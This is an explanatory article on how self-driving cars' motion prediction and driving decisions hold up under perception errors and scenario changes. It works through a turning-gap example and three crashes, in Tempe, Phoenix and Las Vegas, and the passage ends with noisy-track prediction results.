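# Robustness of self-driving cars' motion prediction and decisions to perception errors and scenario changes

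## How a self-driving car predicts and decides, and what robustness requires

A self-driving car, or autonomous vehicle, uses sensors and software to steer, accelerate and brake in place of a human driver. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) observe the surroundings. The software uses their signals to estimate where other road users are and how fast they are moving, predicts where they may be a few seconds later, and chooses a path and a speed. The estimate is never exact, and traffic never repeats exactly. Even at a junction the software has handled many times, it will encounter a slightly different gap, a different truck or a different cyclist the next time.

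Robustness is the ability to cope with both perception errors and scenario changes. Motion prediction estimates the paths other road users may take over the next few seconds. *A survey on robustness in trajectory prediction for autonomous vehicles* (Hagenus, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2024) describes a robust prediction model as one that produces consistent outputs when its record of past movement is slightly perturbed. This standard is reasonable for a forecast but too simple for a driving decision, because some small differences should change the decision.

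### One approaching car, from sensor to plan

A self-driving car is waiting at the end of a side road to turn left onto a main road, where another car is approaching from 90 m away at 15 m/s (54 km/h). In the classical modular design, separate pieces of software deal with the approaching car one after another. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) gives the usual sequence as perception, prediction, planning and control.

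Perception starts with detection. The software finds a group of pixels in a camera image, or points in a lidar scan, that looks like a car and draws a box around it, with a class, position, size and heading. A single image reveals little about speed, so a tracker matches the box with earlier boxes and joins them into a track, the sequence of states attributed to one road user. If the car was 91.5 m away a tenth of a second ago and is 90 m away now, it is approaching at 15 m/s. The object state consists of the position, heading, speed, size and class.

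Motion prediction, often called trajectory prediction, extends the track into the future. Hagenus and colleagues write this as Ŷ = M(X), where X is the observed states of all road users over the last H time steps, M is the model, and Ŷ is their estimated states over the next T steps. A very simple model assumes constant speed, which puts the approaching car at the junction in 90 / 15 = 6.0 s. Learned models often output several paths with a confidence for each, because the car might instead slow down and turn off.

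The planner then chooses the self-driving car's path and speed. Some planners learn to do this from data, and others follow written rules. The Autoware Foundation's *Intersection* documents a rule-based example, the junction module in the open-source driving system Autoware. The module computes when its own car will occupy the junction, adds a margin to each end of that interval, and checks whether any sufficiently confident predicted path of another vehicle overlaps the car's path during that time. If one does, the module places a stop line on the planned path. Control, the last step, turns the plan into steering, throttle and brake commands.

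Engineers like this modular arrangement because they can debug or replace one part at a time. However, *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) notes that a small early mistake, such as a misclassified traffic light, can pass from one part to the next and lead to a wrong path and a collision. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds that developers may tune a perception module to improve detection scores that have little to do with what the planner needs.

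### What changes in an end-to-end model

An end-to-end model is a network that maps sensor data to a driving plan without passing a fixed set of object states between separate modules. Developers train it on the final plan, so errors in the plan lead to corrections throughout the network, including in the layers that process the images. Early versions mapped camera images directly to steering angles, but most current ones do not. Guan and colleagues think the term has become overloaded because many influential models still contain recognisable stages for detection, tracking and prediction, although these stages are trained together to improve the plan.

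*Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), from Alphabet's robotaxi company Waymo, describes a model with two encoders. One fuses camera, lidar and radar data, and the other, a vision-language model, interprets rare scenes such as a burning vehicle. Both feed a decoder that predicts other road users' behavior and generates paths for the car. Training signals run through the whole model, but it still produces explicit objects and road elements, and a separate onboard layer checks each path before the car follows it. According to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, the common contrast between an end-to-end Tesla system and a Waymo system that relies on handwritten rules is at least greatly exaggerated.

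The design affects how a tester can introduce errors. In a modular system, the tester can add 1.5 m to the approaching car's estimated distance and watch what the planner does. If a model represents that distance only as a pattern across thousands of internal numbers, the tester has to alter the image, the lidar points or the scene itself. Joint training may help the planning layers adapt to the perception layers' usual errors, but it offers no obvious protection against unusual ones.

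### How the perceived scene goes wrong

In *PEM*, Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023) write the perceived world as the true world plus an error, W̃ = W + E, and treat the car's response as a function of that sum. A perception error model (PEM) turns a true scene into the kind of faulty scene a real perception system would report. Their errors include missed and false objects, wrong classes, wrong measurements such as position or size, and faults that develop over time, such as lost tracks. It helps to separate wrong measurements into random noise, constant bias and delay, because these affect a planner quite differently. The table applies each kind of error to the approaching car, whose true gap is 6.0 s.

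| Perception error | What the planner receives | Apparent gap |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | The distance jumps between 88.5 and 91.5 m from one moment to the next | 5.9 to 6.1 s |
| Constant bias | Every distance is 1.5 m too long | 6.1 s |
| Delay | The position is 0.1 s old, so the car is 1.5 m closer than it appears | 6.1 s |
| Wrong class | The car carries the label "bicycle" | Depends on how the model expects bicycles to move |
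| Missed object | The road looks empty | No limit |
| False object | A non-existent car appears at 40 m, also at 15 m/s | 2.7 s |
| Swapped tracks | The car receives the history of a neighbour travelling at 12 m/s | 7.5 s |

Averaging over a long enough track removes most noise but not bias. Bias can come from a badly mounted sensor or a heavy load that tilts the car, both causes listed in the Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association's *Automated Driving Safety Evaluation Framework* (2022). The framework also traces one form of delay to the timing of lidar scans, since positions shift as the car and its surroundings move during the scan. Delay errors grow with speed, so a delay of a tenth of a second produces an error of 1.5 m at 15 m/s and 3 m at 30 m/s.

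The categories sometimes overlap. *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving A Lightweight Monitoring Approach* (2021) notes that a large enough position error looks like both a missed car at the true position and a false car at the reported one. It also warns that speed errors lead to wrong predicted motion and therefore wrong safety distances. Swapped tracks also make predictions wrong. *Motion Prediction Performance Analysis for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021) randomly swapped the identities of road users and measured prediction accuracy. Accuracy fell slightly when each track had about a 1% chance of a swap and drastically when the chance exceeded 2%. A model that used no tracks did better than the track-based ones once the chance exceeded 0.8%.

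The direction of a perception error matters as well as its size. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) separates errors that make an unsafe situation look safe from errors that make a safe situation look unsafe. When a car is waiting at the side road, overestimating the gap in traffic can cause a crash, while underestimating it adds a few seconds of waiting. In other situations, errors on the cautious side are also dangerous, because a car that keeps braking for hazards that do not exist creates risks for the traffic behind it.

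### A bounded error is a set of possible scenes

Suppose the engineers know that the measured distance is never wrong by more than 1.5 m and the measured speed never by more than 0.5 m/s. A reading of 90 m and 15 m/s could then come from any combination of a true distance between 88.5 and 91.5 m and a true speed between 14.5 and 15.5 m/s. A bounded perception error thus defines a set of possible scenes around the perceived one, and this set contains the true scene. With several road users, the set contains every combination of their possible states.

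The set can have a shape other than a box, and it can depend on the weather. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) defines it as all the true states that could have produced the observation in the conditions considered. While the car is driving, the method checks whether every state in the set is safe. If so, the controller uses the original reading. Otherwise, it acts on the riskiest state in the set. In simulation, the correction preserved safety in 33 (73%) of 45 cruise-control scenarios in which a camera-based system had become unsafe. Completion times in the corrected scenarios rose by only 2.8% on average. The researchers attribute the remaining failures to sets that did not fully match the real behaviour of the perception system.

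The usual weak point of a bound is that everything built on it, including the formal safety proofs that some control rules offer, holds only if the true scene is in the set of scenes the bound allows. A limit in metres covers noise, bias and delay well enough, but it doesn't cover a car that the software missed altogether. To allow for that, the set would have to include scenes with an additional car.

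### From a situation to a single test

The traffic itself can vary, as well as the car's estimate of it. To describe variations in traffic, most engineers use the three levels that Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer (2018) proposed in *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles*.

A functional scenario describes a situation in words, such as "a car waits to turn left from a side road while another car approaches on the main road". A logical scenario replaces the words with parameters, each with a range of values. In this example, the approaching car might start between 60 and 150 m away and travel at 8 to 20 m/s, on lanes 3.0 to 3.5 m wide. The ranges can carry probabilities, and conditions can tie parameters together. For example, if a car follows a truck round a motorway bend, the truck's position along the lane must always be ahead of the car's. A concrete scenario picks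 one value from every range, such as 90 m, 15 m/s and 3.2 m.

Only a concrete scenario can run as a test. Menzel and colleagues insist that the tester must also add the expected behaviour, since a list of positions and speeds does not specify what the car should do. The term "concrete scenario" is somewhat loose. *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (2025) distinguishes concrete scenarios that fix complete trajectories from those that fix only attributes, a difference that matters when another driver is supposed to react to the car under test.

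One logical scenario contains infinitely many concrete scenarios. Those that share the road layout, the roles and the traffic rules are scenario variants of each other. Testers can't run them all, so they select representative values and values at the edges of the ranges. The Japanese carmakers' framework combines scenario variants with the previous kind of variation, requiring the car to avoid collisions it could foresee and prevent even when something disturbs its perception.

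### When a change should change the driving

How the plan should respond to a change depends on how that change affects the decision. If a pedestrian on the pavement behind the waiting car, walking away from the road, appears half a metre from her true position, the plan should stay the same because the turn doesn't depend on her. If the approaching car is 105 m away instead of 120 m, the turn is still possible, but the self-driving car might reasonably pull out a little faster. This response is proportionate: a small change in the scene produces a small change in speed or path. If the approaching car is 80 m away instead of 100 m, the gap drops from 6.7 s to 5.3 s. With a minimum gap of 6.0 s, the correct decision changes from turning to waiting.

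Li and Yang (2023) show in *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* that the seriousness of an error can't be judged by how much it alters the car's path. A wide detour around a traffic cone that is not really in the way changes the path a lot but does little harm, while a slight shift to the right can make the car hit a cone.

The proposed alternative is to compare actions. In one example, a car 2 m wide drives down the middle of a 6 m road. A cone stands between 2 and 3 m to the left of the centre line, clear of the car, but perception places it between 0 and 1 m to the left, in the car's path. Driving on has a penalty of 10 points if the car hits the cone and none otherwise, while an emergency stop always has a penalty of 5. Driving on is therefore 5 points better than stopping in the true scene but 5 points worse in the perceived one, so the car brakes hard for no reason.

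To isolate the harmful part of the error, Li and Yang treat two things as functions of the cone's position: the error Δμ (perceived minus true probability) and the difference in value between the two actions, ΔU. They then project one onto the other:

Δμ∥ = (⟨Δμ, ΔU⟩ / ‖ΔU‖²) ΔU

The projection is the planning-critical part of the error. The remainder is planning-invariant, meaning it does not affect the comparison between the two actions. In the cone example, ⟨Δμ, ΔU⟩ is −10 and ‖ΔU‖² is 150, so the critical part has a squared size of 100/150, or about 0.67, which is a third of the error's total squared size of 2. If perception had moved the cone 5 m, to the far right edge of the road, the displacement would have been larger but the critical part would have been zero.

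The method assumes a planner with an explicit cost function, which many learned planners lack, but the general point holds without one. Piazzoni and colleagues consider an error critical only if it leads to unsafe behaviour, so misclassifying an obstacle is not critical if the car stops for it anyway.

### Working through the six-second gap

In the side-road example, the car may turn only if the gap is at least 6.0 s, an illustrative figure. For a left turn by a passenger car from a minor road, the National Academies' *Human Factors Guidelines for Road Systems* (2025) give road designers a longer gap of 7.5 s, and allow the same value at any approach speed.

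With the approaching car at 90 m and 15 m/s, the true gap is exactly 6.0 s and the turn is just permissible. Let the distance be wrong by up to 1.5 m and the speed by up to 0.5 m/s. The estimated gap then lies between these two values:

- shortest: (90 − 1.5) / (15 + 0.5) = 5.7 s
- longest: (90 + 1.5) / (15 − 0.5) = 6.3 s

The decision can go either way, depending only on the error at that moment. From 105 m, the same errors give times of 6.7 to 7.3 s, so the car always decides to go.

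The speed error affects the predicted position more than the distance error does. Over six seconds, a speed error of 0.5 m/s adds 3 m of position error, so with the initial distance error of 1.5 m, the prediction can be off by 4.5 m. The errors can therefore change the decision only when the approaching car is within 4.5 m of the 90 m mark, between 85.5 and 94.5 m.

A stricter rule is to turn only if the shortest gap in the set of possible scenes is at least 6.0 s. This makes every turn safe, provided the bound holds, but it does not remove the band of distances in which the decision depends on the perception error. The reading still varies, and so does the shortest gap computed from it. When the approaching car is truly at 90 m, the most favourable reading (91.5 m and 14.5 m/s) just passes the stricter rule. The least favourable reading does not pass until the true distance is 99 m. The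 stricter rule therefore moves the band to between 90 and 99 m, where both turning and waiting are safe, but the car sometimes waits when it could have gone.

Any rule that has the car go for large gaps and wait for small ones must switch at some threshold, and near it a tiny difference in the estimated gap changes the decision. Robustness therefore cannot require that the decision never change, but it can reasonably require that, near the threshold, the car takes the safe option and does not alternate between going and waiting. A car that starts, brakes and starts again as its estimates vary between 5.7 and 6.3 s may end up stationary in the path of the car it was trying to avoid.

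Autoware's junction module switches to "STOP" as soon as it detects a conflict, but returns to "GO" only after the path has stayed clear for a set period. This delay is meant to prevent rapid switching between the two, which the Autoware Foundation calls "chattering of decisions". However, once the car can no longer stop without harsh braking, the module does not insert a stop line, because a sudden stop in the middle of the junction could be worse than carrying on.

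*From Prediction to Planning With Goal Conditioned Lane Graph Traversals* (2023) measures this alternation as the distance between the end points of consecutive plans, which it calls temporal plan instability. At intersections, the distance was 0.58 m for a simple rule-based planner and 3.65 m for a learned prediction model that served as a planner and toggled between alternative paths. A low figure does not mean that a planner drives well, because one that kept to its plan while a child ran into the road would also score well.

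### Measuring predictions and decisions

Researchers usually score motion prediction by the distance between the predicted and true paths. The average displacement error (ADE) is the mean distance over all time steps, and the final displacement error (FDE) is the distance at the last step. When a model outputs several paths, minADE and minFDE are the same two distances for the path closest to the true one. If the closest path is off by 0.5, 1.0 and 3.0 m after one, two and three seconds, minADE = (0.5 + 1.0 + 3.0) / 3 = 1.5 m and minFDE = 3.0 m. The miss rate is the share of cases in which the final error exceeds a chosen limit.

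These scores don't measure how prediction errors affect the car's decision. A final error of 4.5 m gets the same score whether the approaching car started 90 m or 105 m away, but it can reverse the choice to turn only in the 90 m case. The "min" scores also overstate how useful the predictions are to a planner, because they count only the model's most accurate path, and the planner can't know in advance which path that will be.

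Researchers score the driving itself with two kinds of test. An open-loop test scores a model's outputs on recorded data, so the model's choices do not affect what happens next. In a closed-loop test, usually run in a simulator, the car's actions change the scene it sees next. For the side road, an open-loop test would compare the model's plan at each moment with what the human driver did. If the plans alternated between going and waiting, the recording would continue from the human driver's position, and the model's score would drop slightly each time. In a closed-loop test, the car would roll forward and stop in the lane, in the path of the approaching car.

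Guan and colleagues list further reasons why the two kinds of test disagree. Open-loop scores penalise a safe path that differs from the human's, and they cannot show whether a model recovers from its own mistakes. Some models have also scored well on open-loop tests by relying heavily on the car's own speed and recent motion rather than on what the sensors observe. Such a model would look robust to perception errors because it barely uses perception. Some newer benchmarks fall between the two kinds. They use real sensor data and score safety and progress, but the other road users in them do not react to the car. Closed-loop tests are also limited by how accurately the simulator imitates sensors, vehicles and other drivers.

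## Three crashes that followed wrong motion predictions

Crashes on public roads provide evidence that does not depend on a simulator's accuracy. For three of them, official documents describe what the software predicted beforehand. Each time, the software had detected the other road user but predicted the wrong movement. In Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian. In Phoenix in 2023, two Waymo cars hit the same towed pickup truck. In Las Vegas in 2025, a robotaxi from Amazon's Zoox hit a car that had stopped to let it pass.

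### Tempe: a track that kept starting again

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a woman was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, away from any crosswalk. A Volvo SUV with Uber's experimental driving system was approaching in the right-hand lane at 44 mph (20 m/s), with an operator in the driver's seat. The SUV's radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 107 m ahead. The SUV hit her at 39 mph, and she died at the scene.

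The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed those seconds from data that Uber supplied. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the software classified objects as vehicles, pedestrians, bicyclists or "other". It generally assigned a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane the goal of following that lane, and combined this goal with the object's track to predict a path. It assigned no goal to an "other" object, so it treated the object as stationary. Whenever an object's class changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path.

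| Seconds before impact | Class | Earlier positions | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None (first detection) | None |
| 5.2 | Other | None | Stationary, outside the SUV's path |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Dropped | Stationary, outside the SUV's path |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Used | Along the lane to the SUV's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating several times | Dropped at each change | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
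| 2.6 | Bicycle | Dropped | Stationary, outside the SUV's path |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Used | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Dropped | Stationary, partly in the SUV's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Dropped | In the SUV's lane, fully in its path |

Each time the software changed her class, it also discarded the evidence that she was walking. At 3.9 and 2.5 seconds, the class had held just long enough for the software to use a short track. Even then, it predicted that she would travel along the left lane, although she was walking across it, because it gave that goal to vehicles and bicycles.

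If the software had tracked the woman without interruption, a much simpler model could have predicted that she would enter the SUV's path. She was about 3 m from the edge of the left through lane 5.6 seconds before impact and had just entered it at 3.9 seconds, so she was walking at roughly 1.8 m/s. At that speed, she would cross the 4.1 m lane in about 2.4 seconds and step into the SUV's lane 1.5 seconds before impact, which is when the software first calculated that she was partly in its path. At 3.9 seconds, the SUV was still 74 m away and needed about 42 m to stop within Uber's own braking limits.

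Uber had also not included jaywalking among the goals the software could assign to pedestrians, so by default it did not predict that they would cross away from a crosswalk. It could still predict such a crossing from a person's observed speed, but only if it continuously classified that person as a pedestrian, and it never classified her as one.

### The second without braking

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer to the right of an object it had classified as stationary. By 1.2 seconds, the woman was fully in the SUV's path, the manoeuvre was no longer possible, and the software detected an emergency. It then suppressed braking for one second.

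Uber had built in this pause, called action suppression, because it worried that false alarms would cause violent and unnecessary manoeuvres. During the pause, the software checked the hazard and looked for another path. The operator could take over, but received no alert when the pause began. After the pause, the software could brake at up to 7 m/s², with the deceleration increasing at no more than 5 m/s³, but only if this would avoid the collision entirely. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually. In Tempe, the alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator began to steer 0.02 seconds before impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it.

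Removing the pause alone would have changed little. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that if the SUV had started braking 1.2 seconds before impact, within the same limits, it would still have hit the woman at more than 30 mph. Under the limit of 5 m/s³, the brakes would barely have reached full force. When the pause began, the software had already lost most of the time in which moderate braking could have prevented the crash.

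### What the board blamed

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. According to records, her account was streaming a television show. She looked down towards the phone for 34% of the time the SUV was moving on public roads. The board estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and start responding in time to prevent the crash.

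The board also found that Uber had contributed to the crash through poor assessment of safety risks, ineffective oversight of operators, and a lack of measures against automation complacency, the tendency to stop paying attention to a system that rarely fails. About five months before the crash, Uber had gone from two operators per car to one. Supervisors rarely reviewed video from the operator-facing cameras. Uber's self-driving division had no formal safety plan, and its head of operations also served as safety manager despite lacking experience in safety management. Operators told investigators that they had encountered jaywalkers during tests, and their training covered jaywalking, so the board considered a midblock crossing a risk Uber should have anticipated. Other contributing factors were the pedestrian's crossing while impaired by drugs and the Arizona Department of Transportation's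 insufficient oversight of testing.

Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving. Its radar used the same frequencies as Uber's, and the brakes could not prioritize one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated 20 variants of the crash with different walking speeds and crossing angles. Its emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The results are decent evidence that a backup system could have helped, although the simulation assumed ideal sensors and a pedestrian who walked in a straight line at constant speed.

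After the crash, Uber removed action suppression, allowed emergency braking even when it could only reduce the force of an impact, and raised the jerk limit, which caps how quickly braking can increase, to 20 m/s³. It also changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when the object's class changed, and to treat jaywalking as a possible goal. When Uber ran a newer version on the sensor data from the crash, the software classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and began braking more than four seconds before it. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* mentions that this version contained other changes. Because the new software classified her correctly early on, the simulation can't show whether keeping her earlier positions would have saved her if her classification had kept changing.

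### Phoenix: a pickup that did not follow its tow truck

On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was driving straight along a center turn lane. It was towing a pickup backwards and at an angle, so part of the pickup stuck out into the travel lane on the right. A Waymo car approaching from behind in that lane hit the pickup with its front left side. The tow truck kept driving, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup.

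Both cars were moving slightly faster than the pickup, and nobody was hurt. These details come from Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), the form manufacturers file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator.

A towed vehicle normally lines up behind the truck because its rear wheels point straight ahead. This pickup was facing backwards, so its front wheels, which steer, were at the back, and they were turned at a considerable angle. They kept the pickup off to one side for as long as the truck kept moving. Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) attributes the wrong prediction to this "persistent orientation mismatch" between the two vehicles.

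Waymo has not said where its software expected the pickup to go. It may have expected the pickup to swing back into line behind the tow truck and leave the lane clear, or to travel in the direction its body pointed, as nearly every vehicle does. Either mistake could put the pickup's predicted position outside the car's path while the real pickup stayed in it. If a model misjudges the direction of a vehicle moving at 10 m/s by 10°, for example, the predicted position after two seconds is 3.5 m too far to one side, about the width of a lane.

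The self-driving car only needed to stay behind the pickup or pass it with enough room. The pickup was moving steadily along the road, so a constant-speed prediction based on its track would probably have been good enough. The problem seems to have come from a more sophisticated expectation about how vehicles move, which is right for almost all towed vehicles but was wrong for this one.

The second collision shows a risk of using the same software across a fleet. An unusual scene that one Waymo car misjudged could also mislead another minutes later, before anyone had diagnosed the first collision. Among human drivers, one person's misjudgment of an odd-looking tow is little evidence that the next driver will make the same mistake.

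Waymo began installing a software update on 20 December 2023 and had finished by 12 January 2024. It filed the recall of 444 vehicles only in February, after several discussions with NHTSA. The vehicles already had the update by then, so the recall only put the defect and the update on the public record. Waymo wrote in the filing only that the new release contained "the remedy". The public documents do not show whether Waymo changed the software to handle this kind of tow or made predictions depend more on how any vehicle has actually been moving. The second change would protect against many more scenario variants.

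### Las Vegas: too sure that the other driver would go

On 8 April 2025, an empty Zoox robotaxi was driving along a road in Las Vegas when a car approached its lane at right angles. The robotaxi's software predicted that the car would continue into the lane. According to Carrier Management (2025), an insurance trade publication, the robotaxi slowed and steered to the right, but the other car stopped to give way. The Las Vegas Review-Journal adds that the car was in the shoulder lane and that the robotaxi braked hard but could not avoid hitting it. No one was injured.

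Steering right makes sense if the other car is about to move ahead and leave space behind it. Once that car stops, the space is no longer there, and steering right may lead straight into the car.

Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) describes the defect as an "inaccurately confident prediction" about a vehicle that edges out of a driveway and then stops. The robotaxi might plan its path around this prediction and be unable to respond in time when it proved wrong. It was plausible that the car would pull out, since it was already moving towards the lane, but the prediction left too little allowance for the chance that it would stop.

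For example, suppose the robotaxi can either pass behind the other car or brake early. Passing has a penalty of 0 if the other car pulls out and 100 if it stops, because the two then collide. Braking early always has a penalty of 5. The expected penalty for passing is 100 times the probability that the other car stops, so passing is better only if that probability is below 5%.

If the model gives a 2% probability of stopping, the planner calculates an expected penalty of 2 and passes behind. If drivers in this position actually stop 30% of the time, the true expected penalty is 30, six times that of braking. The model's top prediction, that the driver will pull out, is still correct more often than not.

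Scores such as minADE can miss this fault because they do not depend on the probability assigned to each path. A model that gave the stopping path a 2% chance would score as well as one that gave it 30%. Detecting the difference requires checking calibration by comparing predicted probabilities with how often the events occur.

Zoox's analysis found that the problem arose only above 40 mph. The filing does not explain why, but stopping distance is plausibly part of the reason. At a deceleration of 7 m/s², a car needs about 13 m to stop from 30 mph and 29 m from 45 mph, excluding any delay before braking. At lower speeds, the robotaxi can act on a wrong prediction and still have room to correct the mistake.

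Accounts of the other car's approach differ. The filing describes a vehicle that "incrementally encroaches", and NHTSA's *ADS Software Error May Cause Crash* (2025) describes one that "slowly approaches perpendicularly and stops". But Zoox's public statement, quoted in James's *Zoox issues software recall following Las Vegas incident* (2025), described the car as "quickly approaching" the lane. A fast approach would make the prediction more understandable, because a driver who creeps forward is often looking for a gap and may well wait. Without the recorded speeds, it is hard to judge how unreasonable the software's confidence was.

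Zoox paused all driverless operations after the crash and resumed them two days later, except on Las Vegas routes with speeds above 40 mph. It tested a software update in simulation and on cars with human drivers, then installed it on 16 and 17 April. The recall covered 270 vehicles, including robotaxis and test cars with drivers. Zoox did not publish its test results. It would have been useful to know how the updated software behaves when a creeping car does pull out, because a model with lower confidence in all its predictions could make the robotaxi brake at every occupied driveway.

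### Would perfect perception have helped?

Asking what each system would have done with ground truth (exact positions and correct, steady classes) helps separate the three faults. In Tempe, ground truth would probably have prevented the crash. The system would have kept the woman's track history, and even the old software could have predicted from her speed that she would cross. The underlying fault was unstable perception, which the rule about discarding earlier positions turned into a much larger prediction error.

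In Phoenix, giving the model ground-truth data would probably have made no difference. Nothing in Waymo's accounts suggests that the cars measured the pickup's position or angle wrongly. Towed vehicles are common, but this pickup was being towed in an unusual way, and the model predicted its motion wrongly from what may have been accurate data.

Perfect sensors could not have shown what the other driver would do in Las Vegas either, because that driver had not yet stopped when the robotaxi made its plan. No sensor can measure a driver's decision before it affects the car's movement. The prediction was therefore bound to be uncertain, and the software was at fault for putting too much confidence in one outcome.

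The three faults therefore call for different tests. Engineers could look for the Tempe fault by taking a recorded track, changing the object's class every few tenths of a second and checking that the predicted path stays roughly the same. That test would not have uncovered the Phoenix fault, because finding it requires scenario variants with different towing angles. For Las Vegas, a tester could build two variants that are identical until the car in the driveway either stops or pulls out. Until then the robotaxi has the same information in both, so it cannot plan differently for each, and a robust plan must leave it a safe option in either case.

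### What the filings leave undisclosed

The evidence about the Tempe crash is far stronger than for the two later crashes. The NTSB examined the recorded sensor output and published the system's classifications and predicted paths, timed to a tenth of a second. It did not explain why the lidar-based classification alternated so often, but the steps from those changes to the collision are clear.

The recall filings are short forms that the manufacturers completed themselves, so the explanations in them, though plausible, rest on the companies' own accounts. Waymo used the same process for later recalls over school buses and closed freeway lanes. NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026) covers the freeway recall. In the Phoenix filing, Waymo entered "NR", for "not reported", as the cause of the defect, and gave no exact speeds, towing angle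 or predicted path. Zoox named overconfidence as the cause but did not publish the probabilities, the robotaxi's speed or the time between the other car's stop and the impact. Neither company described its software change in enough detail for an outsider to test whether it works on similar scenes.

These three crashes also don't show how often such prediction errors occur. They are on record because each error ended in a collision, whereas a wrong prediction that causes no harm usually isn't publicly recorded. The totals of 444 and 270 are counts of vehicles that ran the affected software, not errors. Uber's cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times, but the NTSB's report does not include how many pedestrians had crossed in front of them or how many tracks the software had dropped without consequence. Waymo called the towing arrangement in Phoenix "exceptionally rare" without giving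 a figure. Its cars had covered more than 10 million driverless miles by then, but calculating an error rate would require knowing how many similar tows they had encountered, including those they passed safely.

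## Motion prediction from noisy vehicle tracks

To measure how quickly predictions get worse as perception errors grow, researchers add errors of a known size to recorded tracks and compare the resulting predictions with what the road users really did. Crash investigations can't measure this, because they show only how one perception error led to one wrong prediction. In *Robust Trajectory Prediction Under Sensing and V2X Noise*, Salehi, Lusvarghi and colleagues (2026) tested five prediction models this way on Argoverse 2, a large public dataset of recorded traffic. Noise of the size they expect from a car's own sensors reduced the models' accuracy only a little. Larger noise, of the kind that affects positions received by radio from other vehicles, made some prediction errors six times as large. Retraining on noisy tracks restored most of the lost accuracy, at least for this kind of noise.

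### Why recorded tracks are cleaner than live ones

A self-driving car has to estimate other road users' positions immediately, from what its sensors have observed so far. The makers of a dataset can process the recording afterward, with more computing power, and use later frames to correct earlier ones. If a truck hides a car for half a second, a live tracker has to guess where the car is, while offline software can fill the gap using the car's positions before and after it. Ettinger, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving*, give both advantages as reasons for producing the tracks of the Waymo Open Motion Dataset offline. They wanted prediction models to capture how road users behave rather than perception noise.

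Argoverse 2 contains 250,000 scenes of 11 seconds each. A model receives the first 5 seconds of each track, at ten positions per second, and predicts the remaining 6. *Argoverse 2* (2023), the paper that introduced the dataset, reports that its makers smoothed positions over time and suppressed tracks that appeared only briefly. Argoverse's *Motion Forecasting* guide gives short fragments a separate label. Models are scored only on road users whose tracks have no gaps, although a car in traffic must also account for those it tracks badly.

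The original tracks, which Salehi and colleagues call noise-free, still "contain errors typical of a real-time 3D tracking method", according to the dataset's makers. The experiment's clean condition is therefore a low-noise condition. The wider concern still holds, because *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025), a survey, finds that models trained on curated tracks often transfer poorly to real cars.

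### Noise from sensors and from other vehicles' messages

For road users that the car's own sensors could detect, Salehi and colleagues drew a random error at every time step from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with a mean of zero. About 68% of such errors are smaller than one standard deviation, σ, and about 95% are smaller than two. The standard deviation grows with the distance d in metres:

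σ = 0.001 × d

This gives position noise of 0.05 m for a car 50 m away and 0.10 m for one 100 m away. The same values also set the noise in speed (in metres per second) and heading (in radians). The heading noise is probably harsher than the position noise, because 0.05 radians is 2.9° and 0.10 radians is 5.7°, while five centimetres hardly matters for a car.

The car learns about other road users through vehicle-to-everything (V2X) communication, in which vehicles and roadside equipment exchange messages by radio. A vehicle usually reports an object's position relative to its own, so if its satellite positioning is 2 m off, the object's reported position is too. This noise doesn't depend on the distance to the receiving car. Salehi and colleagues set σ for this noise between 0.1 and 2.0 m, and up to 5.0 m in an extreme test. A σ of 2.0 m is 40 times the sensing noise for a car 50 m away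 and 20 times the sensing noise for one 100 m away.

They assumed that the sensors detect every unobstructed road user within 90 m. Beyond that, the probability of detection falls linearly to zero at 140 m, so it is 80% at 100 m. The sensors never detect a road user hidden behind another one. A car 50 m away therefore has position noise of 0.05 m while it is visible, and up to 2.0 m once a van blocks the view.

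### Errors in metres and as ratios

The five models (DeMo, DeMo++, QCNet, SIMPL and Forecast-MAE) are transformers, networks that learn how much each part of a scene matters to every other part. Each model predicts six possible paths and gives each path a confidence. The table gives the results for DeMo++. A miss means all six paths end more than 2 m from the true final position.

| Noise in the tracks | minADE, six paths | minFDE, six paths | Miss rate | Final error of the most confident path |
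|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 0.61 m | 1.12 m | 12% | 3.70 m |
| Sensing noise only | 0.86 m | 1.39 m | 16% | 4.20 m |
| Sensing, and received positions with σ = 0.5 m | 1.33 m | 1.88 m | 23% | 5.50 m |
| Sensing, and received positions with σ = 1.0 m | 1.82 m | 2.52 m | 28% | 6.90 m |
| Sensing, and received positions with σ = 2.0 m | 2.46 m | 3.40 m | 33% | 9.03 m |

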